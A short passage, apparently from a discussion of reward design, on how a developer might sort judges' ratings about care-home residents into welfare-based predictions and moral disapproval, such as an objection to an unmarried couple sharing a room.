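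The judge who objects to two unmarried residents sharing a room is a less extreme case. Since the reward is about welfare, the developer can ask her who would be worse off and how. If she answers that the couple will regret it, that is a prediction the home can check, and it belongs with the factual evidence. If she simply thinks the arrangement is immoral, her 0 reflects her view of their conduct rather than anyone's welfare, and the developer can leave it out without judging whether she is right. The developer can keep the fifth judge's objection to heavy sedation, because it concerns what the resident herself would lose.
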